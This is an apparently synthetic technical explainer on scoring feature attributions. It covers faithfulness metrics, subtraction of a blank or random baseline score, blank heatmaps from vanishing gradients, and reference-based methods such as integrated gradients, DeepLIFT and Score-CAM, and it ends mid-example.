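# Subtracting a blank baseline when scoring feature attributions

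## What an explanation score measures and why a blank explanation can score well

A feature attribution is a list of numbers recording how much each part of a model's input contributed to the output. The parts are usually words or word fragments (tokens) for a text classifier, and pixels or patches for an image classifier. An explainer is a method that produces this list for a given model and input. Explainers often disagree, so researchers use evaluation metrics to score how well each attribution matches the model's actual behaviour, a property known as faithfulness or fidelity. A known weakness of these metrics is that a blank explanation, which singles out no part of the input, can score well. Some evaluations therefore subtract the blank explanation's score before comparing explainers, and many of them also divide by the range that remains.

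As heatmaps (attributions drawn over an image) multiplied, researchers needed a metric to evaluate them. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) compared three heatmaps for a picture of the digit 3. The first was random, the second covered the whole digit evenly, and the third marked the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left, which together separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9. A person can rank these by eye. To measure their quality automatically, Samek and colleagues altered the highlighted regions and observed the model's output.

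### Removing words and keeping words

Suppose a classifier labels website comments "attack" or "no attack", and it gives the comment "you are an idiot" a 0.90 probability of "attack" (the figures here are invented). An explainer assigns 0.70 to "idiot", 0.10 to "you", 0.05 to "are" and 0 to "an". To check this attribution, an evaluator edits the comment and runs the model again. The probability of "attack" falls to 0.20 when "idiot" is removed and is 0.85 when "idiot" is the only word left.

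Those two edits correspond to the two metrics that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, made standard. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full input $x$, $R$ for the selected features, $x \setminus R$ for the input without them and $x_R$ for the selected features alone. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency}(R) = f(x) - f(x_R).$$

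Selecting "idiot" gives a comprehensiveness of 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.05. Higher comprehensiveness is better because removing the right words should hurt the prediction, and lower sufficiency is better because those words alone should preserve it. Either number can be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, the explainer LIME had an average sufficiency of −0.079 in ERASER, so the model was on average slightly more confident on LIME's selected words than on the whole text.

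Papers differ on whether higher or lower sufficiency is better, so a reader who assumes the wrong direction will rank the methods in a results table backwards. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) defines sufficiency as $1 - \max(0, f(x) - f(x_R))$, so higher is better and the selection above scores 0.95. This version is capped at 1, even when the selected words make the model more confident than the full input does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) still uses the older convention, in which lower is better.

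Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also measure different things, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The difference is easiest to see when the input is redundant. Carton and colleagues show a Wikipedia comment containing two insults, only one of which the human annotator had marked. The marked words scored a perfect 1.0 on (reversed) sufficiency but 0.001 on comprehensiveness, because the other insult was enough for the model to make the same prediction once the marked words were removed.

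### Curves and AOPC

Both formulas need a set of selected words, but most explainers give each word a score instead. ERASER ranks the words by score and keeps the top ones, up to the average length of the human annotators' selections in each dataset. The alternative is to remove features one after another and score the whole resulting curve.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion, the two most common curves for scoring image attributions. For deletion, the evaluator masks pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. A good attribution makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a small area under the curve is better. For insertion, the evaluator starts from an empty or heavily blurred canvas and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is better. Both curves are still widely used, and *Learn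 to Rank* (2026) trains an explainer directly on a differentiable version of them.

The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the mean drop in output over all the removal steps. With $N$ features and a fixed order of removal,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[f(x) - f(x \text{ with the first } i \text{ features removed})\right].$$

Suppose that removing "idiot", "you", "are" and "an" in turn leaves probabilities of 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The drops from 0.90 are 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and their mean, the AOPC, is 0.775. When words are removed from most to least important, as here, AOPC is a form of comprehensiveness, and higher is better. It also equals the starting probability minus the mean of the deletion curve. The four remaining probabilities average 0.125, and 0.90 minus 0.125 is 0.775.

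*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) computes sufficiency with the same formula but removes the least important features first, so lower is better. In the example, dropping "an", "are" and "you" might leave the model's output at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.85 before the last step empties the comment and lowers it to 0.05. The mean drop is 0.23. Nearly all of it (0.85 divided by 4, or about 0.21) comes from that last step, which is the same for every order. A score of 0.23 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the lowest and highest scores any order can get on this model and input, and those limits vary a good deal between models.

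ERASER computes AOPC differently. It removes the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averages over those stages, so its comprehensiveness never includes a score for the empty text. Scores computed in the two ways are not interchangeable, even though both are called AOPC.

| Metric | What the evaluator computes | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Drop in output after removing the selected features | Higher |
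| Sufficiency, as in ERASER | Drop in output after keeping only the selected features | Lower |
| Sufficiency, as in Carton and colleagues | One minus that drop, with negative drops set to zero | Higher |
| Deletion | Area under the curve, removing the most important first | Lower |
| Insertion | Area under the curve, restoring the most important first | Higher |
| AOPC, most important first | Mean drop in output | Higher |
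| AOPC, least important first | Mean drop in output | Lower |

### Three different things called "baseline"

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the formulas behind named properties of explanations and found papers using one term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. The term "baseline" is especially confusing because it has three meanings that can all appear in a single experiment.

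An explainer may need a *reference input* that stands for the absence of everything. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attributions relative to this input, which they call the baseline. It is a black image for a vision model or an all-zero embedding for a text model. They advise developers to check that the model's output on the reference input is near zero. Their method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and the reference input, so if the reference output is near zero, the attributions can be read as shares of the output on the real input.

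A metric needs a *replacement value* to put in place of a removed feature, such as a mask token, grey, blur or noise. Petsiuk and his co-authors used constant values for deletion and a blurred canvas for insertion, partly because a classifier can mistake an oval patch on a plain canvas for a balloon. They noted that the blurred canvas raises every explainer's insertion score. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) call the replacement value a "baseline". They ran more than 15 explainers on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed with the replacement value.

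They also show that the problem arises even in a linear model, where changing only the filler changes which explainers score best. Setting feature $i$ to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the best explainers account for both, as gradient times input does. Adding random noise to the feature instead changes the output by an amount that depends on the weight but not the value, so plain gradient methods score best.

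The third meaning, the *null score*, is the one that matters for subtraction. It is the score that a metric gives to an uninformative explanation. This *null explanation* might be an empty selection or a random ordering. Unlike a reference input or a replacement value, the null score is a number on the metric's own scale, so one can subtract it from another score.

The three are easy to confuse partly because one text can serve all of them. Edin and his co-authors use the mask token both in several of their explainers and in AOPC (for GPT-2, which has no mask token, they use the end-of-sequence token). A fully masked text is therefore both the reference input for those explainers and the end point of every removal sequence. An evaluator would also run the model on that text to measure the sufficiency of an empty selection.

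### How selecting nothing scores 0.97

Suppose the comment classifier assigns a probability of 0.98 to "no attack" for a friendly comment and 0.95 for an empty text. The second figure is the model's default. An explainer that selects no words leaves an empty text, so its explanation gets a nearly perfect sufficiency score: 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03 in ERASER's convention, where 0 is ideal, or 0.97 in the reversed convention, where 1 is ideal.

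Carton and his co-authors report such a case from WikiAttack, a dataset of Wikipedia comments in which annotators highlighted personal attacks. The comment "makes sense . have a good one ." contained nothing to highlight, but its empty human explanation still scored 0.971 on sufficiency because their model predicts "no attack" for empty input. Across the dataset, highlights cover less than 5 per cent of a harmless comment on average, compared with about 35 per cent of an attacking one.

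The score of 0.971 is correct. The model predicts "no attack" without any words, and for a harmless comment an empty explanation may well be the right one. But the score cannot separate a good explainer from a useless one, because any selection that does not push the model towards "attack" will score about 0.97 or above. Comprehensiveness helps little on the same comment, since selecting nothing scores 0 and selecting every word scores only 0.03. This matters in practice when explainers return blank maps, in which every feature has the same value, as gradient methods can do when gradients vanish.

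The baseline can be a random explanation instead of a blank one. ERASER reports scores for random token orderings, averaged over ten runs. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, random ordering and ordering by the model's attention weights both had a sufficiency of 0.122, where lower is better. On film reviews, attention scored 0.097 and random ordering 0.330. Attention therefore did no better than chance on FEVER but far better than chance on the reviews, even though its two scores look similar and fairly good on their own. ERASER includes the random scores for reference but does not subtract them. *A general approach to compute the relevance of middle-level input features* (2020) plots every AOPC curve relative to the curve for a random order.

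The same problem affects images at the start of the insertion curve, where the canvas is pure filler. Picard and his co-authors found that the classifier confidently predicted some class for most of the fillers they tried. If that class is the one being explained, every explainer starts with a high score before it restores any pixels.

### Subtracting the null score, and dividing by the range

The general correction for an explanation $E$ under a metric $S$ is

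$$\text{normalised score}(E) = \frac{S(E) - S(\text{null})}{S(\text{upper}) - S(\text{null})},$$

where $S(\text{upper})$ is the best score attainable, or the best that the evaluator is willing to assume. A value of 0 means that the explanation did no better than the null explanation, and 1 means that it reached the stated limit. A negative value means that it did worse than the null explanation. Values above 1 are possible too, and they show that the stated limit was not really a limit.

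The formula works for either sign convention, as long as "upper" means the best possible score. Suppose an explainer picks a few words from the friendly comment, and the model gives "no attack" 0.97 on those words alone. In the reversed convention, the explanation's sufficiency is 0.99, the null score is 0.97 and the limit is 1, so the normalised score is 0.02/0.03, or about 0.67. In ERASER's convention, the corresponding values are 0.01, 0.03 and 0, which give the same normalised score.

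ERASER's averages supply a negative example. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, attention had a sufficiency of 0.583 and random ordering 0.487, and lower is better. With 0 as the limit, attention comes out at about −0.20. The same calculation gives 0 on FEVER and about 0.71 on the film reviews. (Zero is an assumed limit here, since ERASER allows sufficiency to go negative.)

Some evaluations compute only the numerator. Subtracting the baseline moves the zero point, but the result is still a difference in probability. Dividing converts that difference to a share of the available range, which can reverse a comparison between inputs. For the earlier comment "you are an idiot", the model gives "attack" a probability of 0.90 on the full text and 0.05 on the empty one. A mediocre explainer might select words that bring the probability to 0.45.

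| | Friendly comment | Insulting comment |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Null score | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Score minus null score | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Divided by the range | 0.67 | 0.47 |

The explanation of the insult scores much higher under subtraction, while the explanation of the friendly comment scores higher under division. Neither result is a mistake, because the two methods measure different things. The difference of 0.40 is the amount of the model's output that the selected words account for, while 0.67 is the fraction of a very small gap that they close. Because the gap is so small, the ratio is sensitive to small changes in the output. If the model had given 0.96 instead of 0.97 on the selected words, the normalised score would have halved to 0.33. A paper that reports a "baseline-corrected" score should therefore state whether the score was divided,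 and by what.

Statisticians have long used a correction of this form. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 to measure agreement between two annotators, is $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two annotators who both label nearly everything "no attack" will agree most of the time even if neither reads carefully, and kappa discounts that agreement. DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.618 to 0.854 for the people who marked up their datasets, but they don't correct the explainers' faithfulness scores in the same paper.

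## Finding and counting blank attribution maps

Most blank maps come from explainers that rely on gradients. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly. The simplest explainers use this gradient as the attribution, so the map is blank if the gradient is zero for every feature. This tends to happen on the inputs where the model is most confident.

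### How a gradient vanishes

A two-class model computes a raw score $z$, called the logit, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The sigmoid is steep near $z = 0$ and almost flat for large $z$. By the chain rule, the gradient for feature $x_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the slope of the sigmoid. It is never exactly zero, but a computer stores $p$ to a limited number of digits. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. At a logit of 20 the true $p$ is closer to 1 than that, so the computer rounds it to 1 and computes $1-p$ as 0. In 16-bit arithmetic this happens at a logit of about 8.

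| Logit | True $p(1-p)$ | From a 32-bit $p$ | From a 16-bit $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 0.0066 | 0.0068 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0 | 0 |

The factor is the same for every feature, so it shrinks the attributions without changing their order. Suppose three features have logit gradients of 3, 1 and 0.5. At a logit of 10, their probability gradients are about 0.00014, 0.000045 and 0.000023, in the same order and proportions. At a logit of 20, in 32-bit arithmetic, all three are 0, so the features can no longer be ranked.

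Models with more than two classes use a softmax, which turns a list of logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The gradient for class $c$ is then

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

As $p_c$ approaches 1, the probabilities $p_k$ of all the other classes approach 0, and so does the sum. Explaining the logit $z_c$ instead of the probability avoids this, but it changes what the map measures. A patch of fur that raises the "dog" and "cat" logits equally gets credit in a map for the "dog" logit, while in the formula above the two effects cancel.

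Gradients can also vanish inside the network, where switching to the logit doesn't help. Many networks use the function ReLU$(z) = \max(0, z)$, which is flat for every negative input. Sundararajan and his co-authors give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is exactly 0 at any numerical precision, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. In a large network, some routes from input to output may be flat while others are not. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) gives this partial loss of signal as the cause of heatmaps that cover only part of an object.

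### How Grad-CAM clips a map to zero

Grad-CAM, a common explainer for image classifiers, has a further way of producing a blank. It takes a convolutional layer of the network, whose output is a stack of small grids $A^k$ called feature maps. Each grid records where in the image the layer responded to some pattern. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class output over each grid to get a weight $w_k$, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

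$$L = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w_k A^k\right).$$

The map is blank if the gradients vanish, because the weights then vanish too. It is also blank if the weighted sum is negative everywhere, however large the gradients are. For example, sums of −1.4, −0.9, −0.5 and −0.3 at four positions give a clear ranking, but the ReLU sets them all to 0.

*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method, uses the ReLU to remove negative values, which it attributes to confusion between several classes in one image. It reports that removing the ReLU raised the error by 15.3 per cent in a test of how well the maps locate objects. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the ReLU a heuristic but defends applying it after the summation, arguing that the map should highlight only regions with a positive total contribution.

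Some variants apply a ReLU to the gradients instead. The weights then cannot be negative, and if the feature maps contain no negative values, the sum cannot be wholly negative. This prevents blank maps caused by clipping, but not those caused by saturation. One such variant is Grad-CAM++, a well-known successor to Grad-CAM. According to *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022), its extra coefficients are nearly constant in practice, and its terms are zero wherever the gradients are zero. Grad-CAM++ is therefore unlikely to fill in Grad-CAM maps that are blank because of saturation.

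### Dark heatmaps and empty maps in practice

In *RSI-Grad-CAM*, Lucas, Lerma and colleagues (2022) studied how close Grad-CAM's maps come to being blank in ordinary use. They ran Grad-CAM on 12,525 images that VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, classified correctly. Each image had one labelled object filling less than half the frame. In a separate test, the network recognised a picture of guitar picks with a probability of 100 per cent, and the Grad-CAM heatmap was too faint to see. When the output was far from 100 per cent, Grad-CAM's maps looked much like those of the paper's own method, which accumulates gradients along a path of inputs.

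Evaluators usually rescale a map to run from 0 to 1 before they display or score it. To avoid dividing by zero, Lucas and her co-authors added a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator:

$$L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L - \min L}{\max L - \min L + \varepsilon}.$$

They call a heatmap "dark" if its brightest pixel is below 0.5 after this scaling, which happens exactly when the raw range, $\max L - \min L$, is smaller than $\varepsilon$. They counted the dark heatmaps for several values of $\varepsilon$ and averaged the network's output over the images that produced them. Grad-CAM produced its dark heatmaps when the output was close to 1, as expected from saturation.

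The number of dark maps depends on $\varepsilon$ as well as on the explainer. If a raw map's values run from 0 to $10^{-9}$, setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, as Lucas and colleagues did in their main tests, gives a brightest pixel of 0.09, and the map is dark. Setting $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ raises that pixel to 0.999, and the same map looks normal. A map whose raw values are all exactly 0 stays dark whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. A count of dark maps therefore means little unless the paper also gives $\varepsilon$.

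A dark heatmap is not necessarily a blank map, either. The scaling preserves the order of the pixels, so deletion and insertion, which use only the order, give a dark heatmap the same score as a bright one. Brightness does affect metrics that use the map's values, such as Average Drop, which multiplies the image by the map and measures the proportion by which the class probability falls. With a dark heatmap, the network receives a nearly black image. Grad-CAM nevertheless did best on this metric at VGG-19's last convolutional block, so a good average score is no evidence that an explainer never fails.

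These dark heatmaps must come from small gradients rather than clipping. For a fair comparison with their own method, Lucas and her co-authors used the variant of Grad-CAM that keeps only positive gradients, and VGG-19's feature maps contain no negative values at the layers they tested, so there were no negative values to clip. They suggest removing the softmax but report no measurements of the effect. They also note that the original description of Grad-CAM uses the scores from before the softmax, so an implementation that follows it would probably produce fewer dark heatmaps than theirs did.

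In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) encountered empty maps on transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 explainers to convolutional networks and transformers and scores the results with 20 metrics. Transformers often use activation functions that can output negative numbers, and discarding the negative part can leave the maps from Grad-CAM and related methods empty. They write in one appendix that the maps would "often be empty" and in another only that the output would sometimes be zero, but they don't give a count in either. LATEC takes absolute values instead of discarding the negative ones.

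Taking absolute values fills the map but changes its meaning. In the four-position example above, −1.4, −0.9, −0.5 and −0.3 become 1.4, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, so the position that counts most strongly against the class now ranks first. *Grad-CAM* tests a related change, taking the absolute value of each derivative. The error fell by 1.5 per cent, although the maps looked slightly worse. Most ImageNet pictures contain only one class, so a test on them would rarely reveal that a map confuses one class with another.

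Rounding can also create blank maps after the explainer has finished. LATEC includes 326,790 stored maps, and converting them from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers would save disk space. Klein and colleagues tried this and advise against it because rounding produced all-zero maps and infinite or undefined scores. Using 16 bits would be even riskier. The smallest positive 16-bit number is about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, so a map whose largest value is $10^{-8}$ would become entirely zero.

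### What evaluation code does with a blank map

Rescaling is usually the first step to fail. If every value in a map is the same, min-max scaling without an $\varepsilon$ in the denominator divides 0 by 0, which gives NaN ("not a number"). *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark on 1,000 images, still scales every map this way after taking absolute values.

Quantus, a Python library of explanation metrics, offers several ways to normalize an attribution map. The default divides the map by its largest absolute value. The Quantus developers adopted it because the previous default treated positive and negative values differently. This method turns a constant non-zero map into all ones or all minus ones, but an all-zero map makes the divisor zero. The documentation doesn't describe any special handling of that case, so an evaluator would need to run an all-zero array through the installed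 version to see what it returns.

Another option in the library divides by the square root of the mean squared value. It follows *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2022), which criticises the maximum as an unstable statistic. One extreme pixel can set the scale and make the rest of a map look empty. The mean square is less sensitive to a single pixel, but it is also zero for an all-zero map.

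Captum, an interpretability library for PyTorch, has had a check for near-zero attributions in its display code. GitHub user andreimargeloiu quoted the check in *Why not scale values when attribution values smaller than 1e-5?* in June 2020. If the scale factor (the largest value after outliers are removed) is below $10^{-5}$, the code skips the scaling and warns that the attributions are probably all close to zero. This affects only the picture, not the attributions. But a map with a range of $10^{-6}$ would look blank under that rule and normal under an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$.

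A NaN makes an ordinary average NaN too, which the evaluator will at least notice. Averaging functions that skip missing values are more dangerous here, because they silently drop all the blank images, even though the evaluator never decided to exclude them.

If no NaN appears, the code sorts the pixels by importance. In a blank map they are all tied, and a stable sort leaves tied items in their original order, so deletion removes pixels from the top left to the bottom right. The resulting score reflects this scan order rather than the explainer. Suppose an image has ten rows of pixels and the class probability starts at 0.90. Removing the four rows that contain the object lowers it to 0.70, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05 in turn, and removing any other row changes nothing, so the AOPC of the blank map depends only on where the object is.

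| Rows containing the object | AOPC of a blank map, scanned from the top |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.740 |
| 4 to 7 | 0.485 |
| 7 to 10 | 0.230 |

With text, too, the order in which tied words are removed depends on the code. A blank attribution gives every word in "you are an idiot" the same score, so code that keeps tied words in reading order removes "idiot" last. Some programs instead sort from lowest to highest and then reverse the list, which puts "idiot" first, as the best possible ranking would.

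Maps that are only partly blank also contain ties. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets every negative position to 0, and *Fusion-CAM* sets a chosen percentage of the weakest positions to 0 to remove noise. When the evaluator removes the most important pixels first, these ties affect only the end of the curve. When a sufficiency curve removes the least important features first, the tied positions are removed at the start, so the beginning of the curve is arbitrary.

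Breaking ties at random and averaging the scores over several runs solves this problem. For an entirely blank map, the result is the average score of a random ordering, which is one common choice of null score.

Other metrics react differently to an all-zero map. The results below follow from the way Klein and colleagues describe three of LATEC's metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | Result for an all-zero map |
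|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correlation between attributions and changes in output | Undefined, because a constant has no correlation |
| Max Sensitivity | Largest change in the map after a small change to the input | 0, the best possible, if the map stays blank |
| Effective Complexity | Number of values above a threshold | 0, the simplest possible |

An explainer that always returned zeros would score very well on stability and simplicity. A benchmark that averages such metrics with faithfulness scores can give an explainer a higher overall score for returning blank maps.

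### Telling a true blank from a numerical failure

A blank map can be accurate. At $x = 2$ in Sundararajan's example, small changes to the input leave the output unchanged. To test for this, the evaluator runs the model in 64-bit arithmetic, changing each feature slightly in both directions and then changing several together. If neither the logit nor the probability changes, the model is locally insensitive and the blank map is correct for small changes.

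A blank map may still be a poor explanation of the prediction. Moving $x$ from 2 to 1.9 has no effect, but moving it to 0 removes the whole output. Deletion and comprehensiveness measure large changes like this, so the evaluator should also test removing features. In the friendly comment from the previous section, removing every word lowers the probability only from 0.98 to 0.95, so a blank map is reasonable for both small changes and full removal.

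To test for a numerical failure, the evaluator can recompute the map in 64-bit arithmetic with the logit as the target, keeping the raw values from before any scaling. If differences between features appear, the original map was blank because of saturation or rounding. Switching to 64 bits without changing the target to the logit is not enough, since $p$ still rounds to 1 at a logit of about 37. For a sigmoid, the evaluator can also compute $1-p$ directly as $1/(1+e^{z})$, which stays above zero at a logit of 20 even in 32-bit arithmetic.

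Saturation makes the distinction somewhat less clear. At a logit of 20, lowering the logit by one unit changes the probability by less than $4 \times 10^{-9}$, so a map of tiny values is accurate. But the features still differ in their effect on the logit, so a map that gives them identical values is inaccurate. The evaluator should treat the lost ranking as a failure because most faithfulness metrics use it.

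Another check for Grad-CAM is to look at the weighted sum before the final ReLU. If the sum varies but is negative everywhere, the map is blank because it contained only evidence against the class, which the ReLU set to zero, and not because of rounding or insensitivity.

### Dropping blanks, scoring them or replacing them

Suppose explainer A returns a blank map on 20 of 100 images and scores 0.70 on each of the other 80. Explainer B scores 0.65 on all 100. Higher scores are better, and the null score is 0.30 on every image.

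| Treatment of A's blanks | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.70 | 0.65 | A |
| Give them the null score | 0.62 | 0.65 | B |
| Use B's map in their place | 0.69 | 0.65 | A with fallback |

The second row is $0.80 \times 0.70 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.62$. With these scores, B scores higher than A once A is blank on more than 12.5 per cent of images. This threshold is the gap between the explainers (0.05) divided by the gap between A and the null score (0.40).

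Scoring A without the blank maps shows only how good its maps are when it produces one. That is useful to someone developing A, provided the paper also reports the 20 failures, but it is a poor basis for choosing an explainer, because a user with one of those 20 images gets nothing from A.

The comparison should at least use the same images for both explainers. Saturation makes blank maps more likely on confident predictions, so the dropped images are not a random sample. B might average 0.72 on the 80 images where A's map isn't blank and 0.37 on the other 20. Its overall average would be 0.65, but it would beat A on those 80.

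Giving blank maps the null score is the better default when comparing explainers, because a blank map contains no more information than the null explanation. It also removes the accidental scores that tied pixels produce. Correct blanks need separate treatment, though. The one for the friendly comment would have a raw score of 0.97 but a normalised score of 0, the same as a numerical failure. An evaluator who has run the tests above can report correct blanks and numerical failures separately.

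The choice of average can cancel the effect of this policy. LATEC takes the median score of 50 images for each combination of settings. In the example, A's median is 0.70 even with all 20 blanks counted at 0.30, so A would still rank above B.

A fallback explainer suits a working system, where the user needs some map for every image. The fallback must not fail for the same reason as the original method, which rules out Grad-CAM++ for saturated outputs. Integrated gradients and Score-CAM, which weights feature maps without using gradients, are more plausible candidates. The resulting score measures the combination, not A alone, and depends on how well the fallback handles the difficult images. If B scores only 0.37 on those 20, A with B as its fallback averages 0.63, and using B throughout would be better.

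## Attributing by difference from a blank input when gradients vanish

Integrated gradients and Score-CAM can fill in maps that plain gradients leave empty because both compare the model's output on the input with its output on a blank one. In the earlier example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0, but $f(2) - f(0) = 1$. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2024) traces this failure to the lack of a reference point that represents the feature's absence.

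Removing one feature at a time doesn't always solve the problem. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with two inputs, equivalent to $f = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. When both inputs are 1, both gradients are 0, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. Setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0. An explainer therefore has to measure the difference from a reference input in which every feature is absent and divide that difference among the features.

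### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors introduced, moves in a straight line from the reference input $x'$ to the real input $x$ and accumulates the gradient on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's total change along that line. With $x' = 0$ and $x = 2$, the point on the line is $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the attribution is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. In the two-input network, the same calculation gives each input 0.5.

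In both cases the attributions add up to the change in output. This property, called completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

Suppose the comment classifier gives a fully masked text the same outputs as an empty one. With the masked text as the reference, the attributions for "you are an idiot" add up to 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. Those for the friendly comment add up to only 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03.

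Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. A method that averages over the orders in which the features could switch from their reference values to their input values assigns 0.5 to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either somewhat subjective.

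The same paper argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to treat interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers new sets of axioms that uniquely identify the method. Completeness holds for every reference input, so it gives no basis for choosing one.

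Completeness is still useful for catching numerical errors. Software approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at a limited number of points, and with too few points it can return an attribution of 0. Suppose $x = 100$ in the one-feature example, so the gradient is non-zero only on the first 1 per cent of the line. If the software splits the line into 20 equal steps and evaluates the gradient at the middle of each, the first point is at $\alpha = 0.025$, so every gradient is 0. The computed attribution is then 0, although completeness requires 1. With 500 steps, the computed attribution is 1.

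Real image classifiers behave similarly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Distill, 2020) plots the output of an ImageNet network along the line, and the output levels off at small values of $\alpha$. The article recommends comparing the sum of the attributions with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding points if the gap is large.

### DeepLIFT's finite differences

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass through the network. It first records each neuron's activation on the reference input. Then, working backwards from the output, it replaces each local slope with a multiplier, the change in a neuron's output divided by the change in its input:

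$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}.$$

In the one-feature example, $1 - x$ goes from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input, and its ReLU goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is $(0-1)/(-1-1) = 0.5$, whereas its gradient at the input is 0. The steps before and after the ReLU each have a slope of −1, so the overall multiplier is $(-1)(0.5)(-1) = 0.5$. Multiplying this by the change in $x$, which is 2, gives a contribution of 1.

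DeepLIFT's contributions also add up to the difference from the reference output, but Sundararajan and colleagues object that finite differences, unlike derivatives, do not generally obey the chain rule. Two networks that compute the same function with different internal structures can therefore receive different attributions. Integrated gradients avoids this because it uses only ordinary gradients.

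The two groups also differ on the $\min$ example. DeepLIFT's basic rule for nonlinear functions gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and her co-authors consider this misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum, and they add a second rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

### Score-CAM and the score of a blank image

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Score-CAM*, apply the idea of a difference from a blank input to feature maps. Score-CAM combines the feature maps $A^k$ in the same way as Grad-CAM, but it finds their weights by running the model on masked images:

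1. Enlarge the feature map to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply the image by this mask, which keeps the regions where the feature map is strong and fades out the rest.
3. Run the model on the masked image and take the score $s_k$ of the class.
4. Subtract $b$, the score of the same class on a blank image.

The paper then gives two different versions of the next step. Its formal definition uses the difference $s_k - b$ directly as the weight. Its algorithm, which describes the implementation, first passes the differences through a softmax across the feature maps, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1. In that version the score of the blank image cancels:

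$$\frac{e^{s_k - b}}{\sum_j e^{s_j - b}} = \frac{e^{-b}\,e^{s_k}}{e^{-b}\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The program could skip the blank image altogether and produce the same map. Without the softmax, the constant stays:

$$\sum_k (s_k - b)A^k = \sum_k s_k A^k - b\sum_k A^k.$$

A higher $b$ now lowers the attribution map most where the sum of the feature maps is largest, which can change the ranking of positions. Suppose a layer has two feature maps, whose masked images score 5 and 4. At position P the first map is 1 and the second is 0, and at position Q they are 0 and 2.

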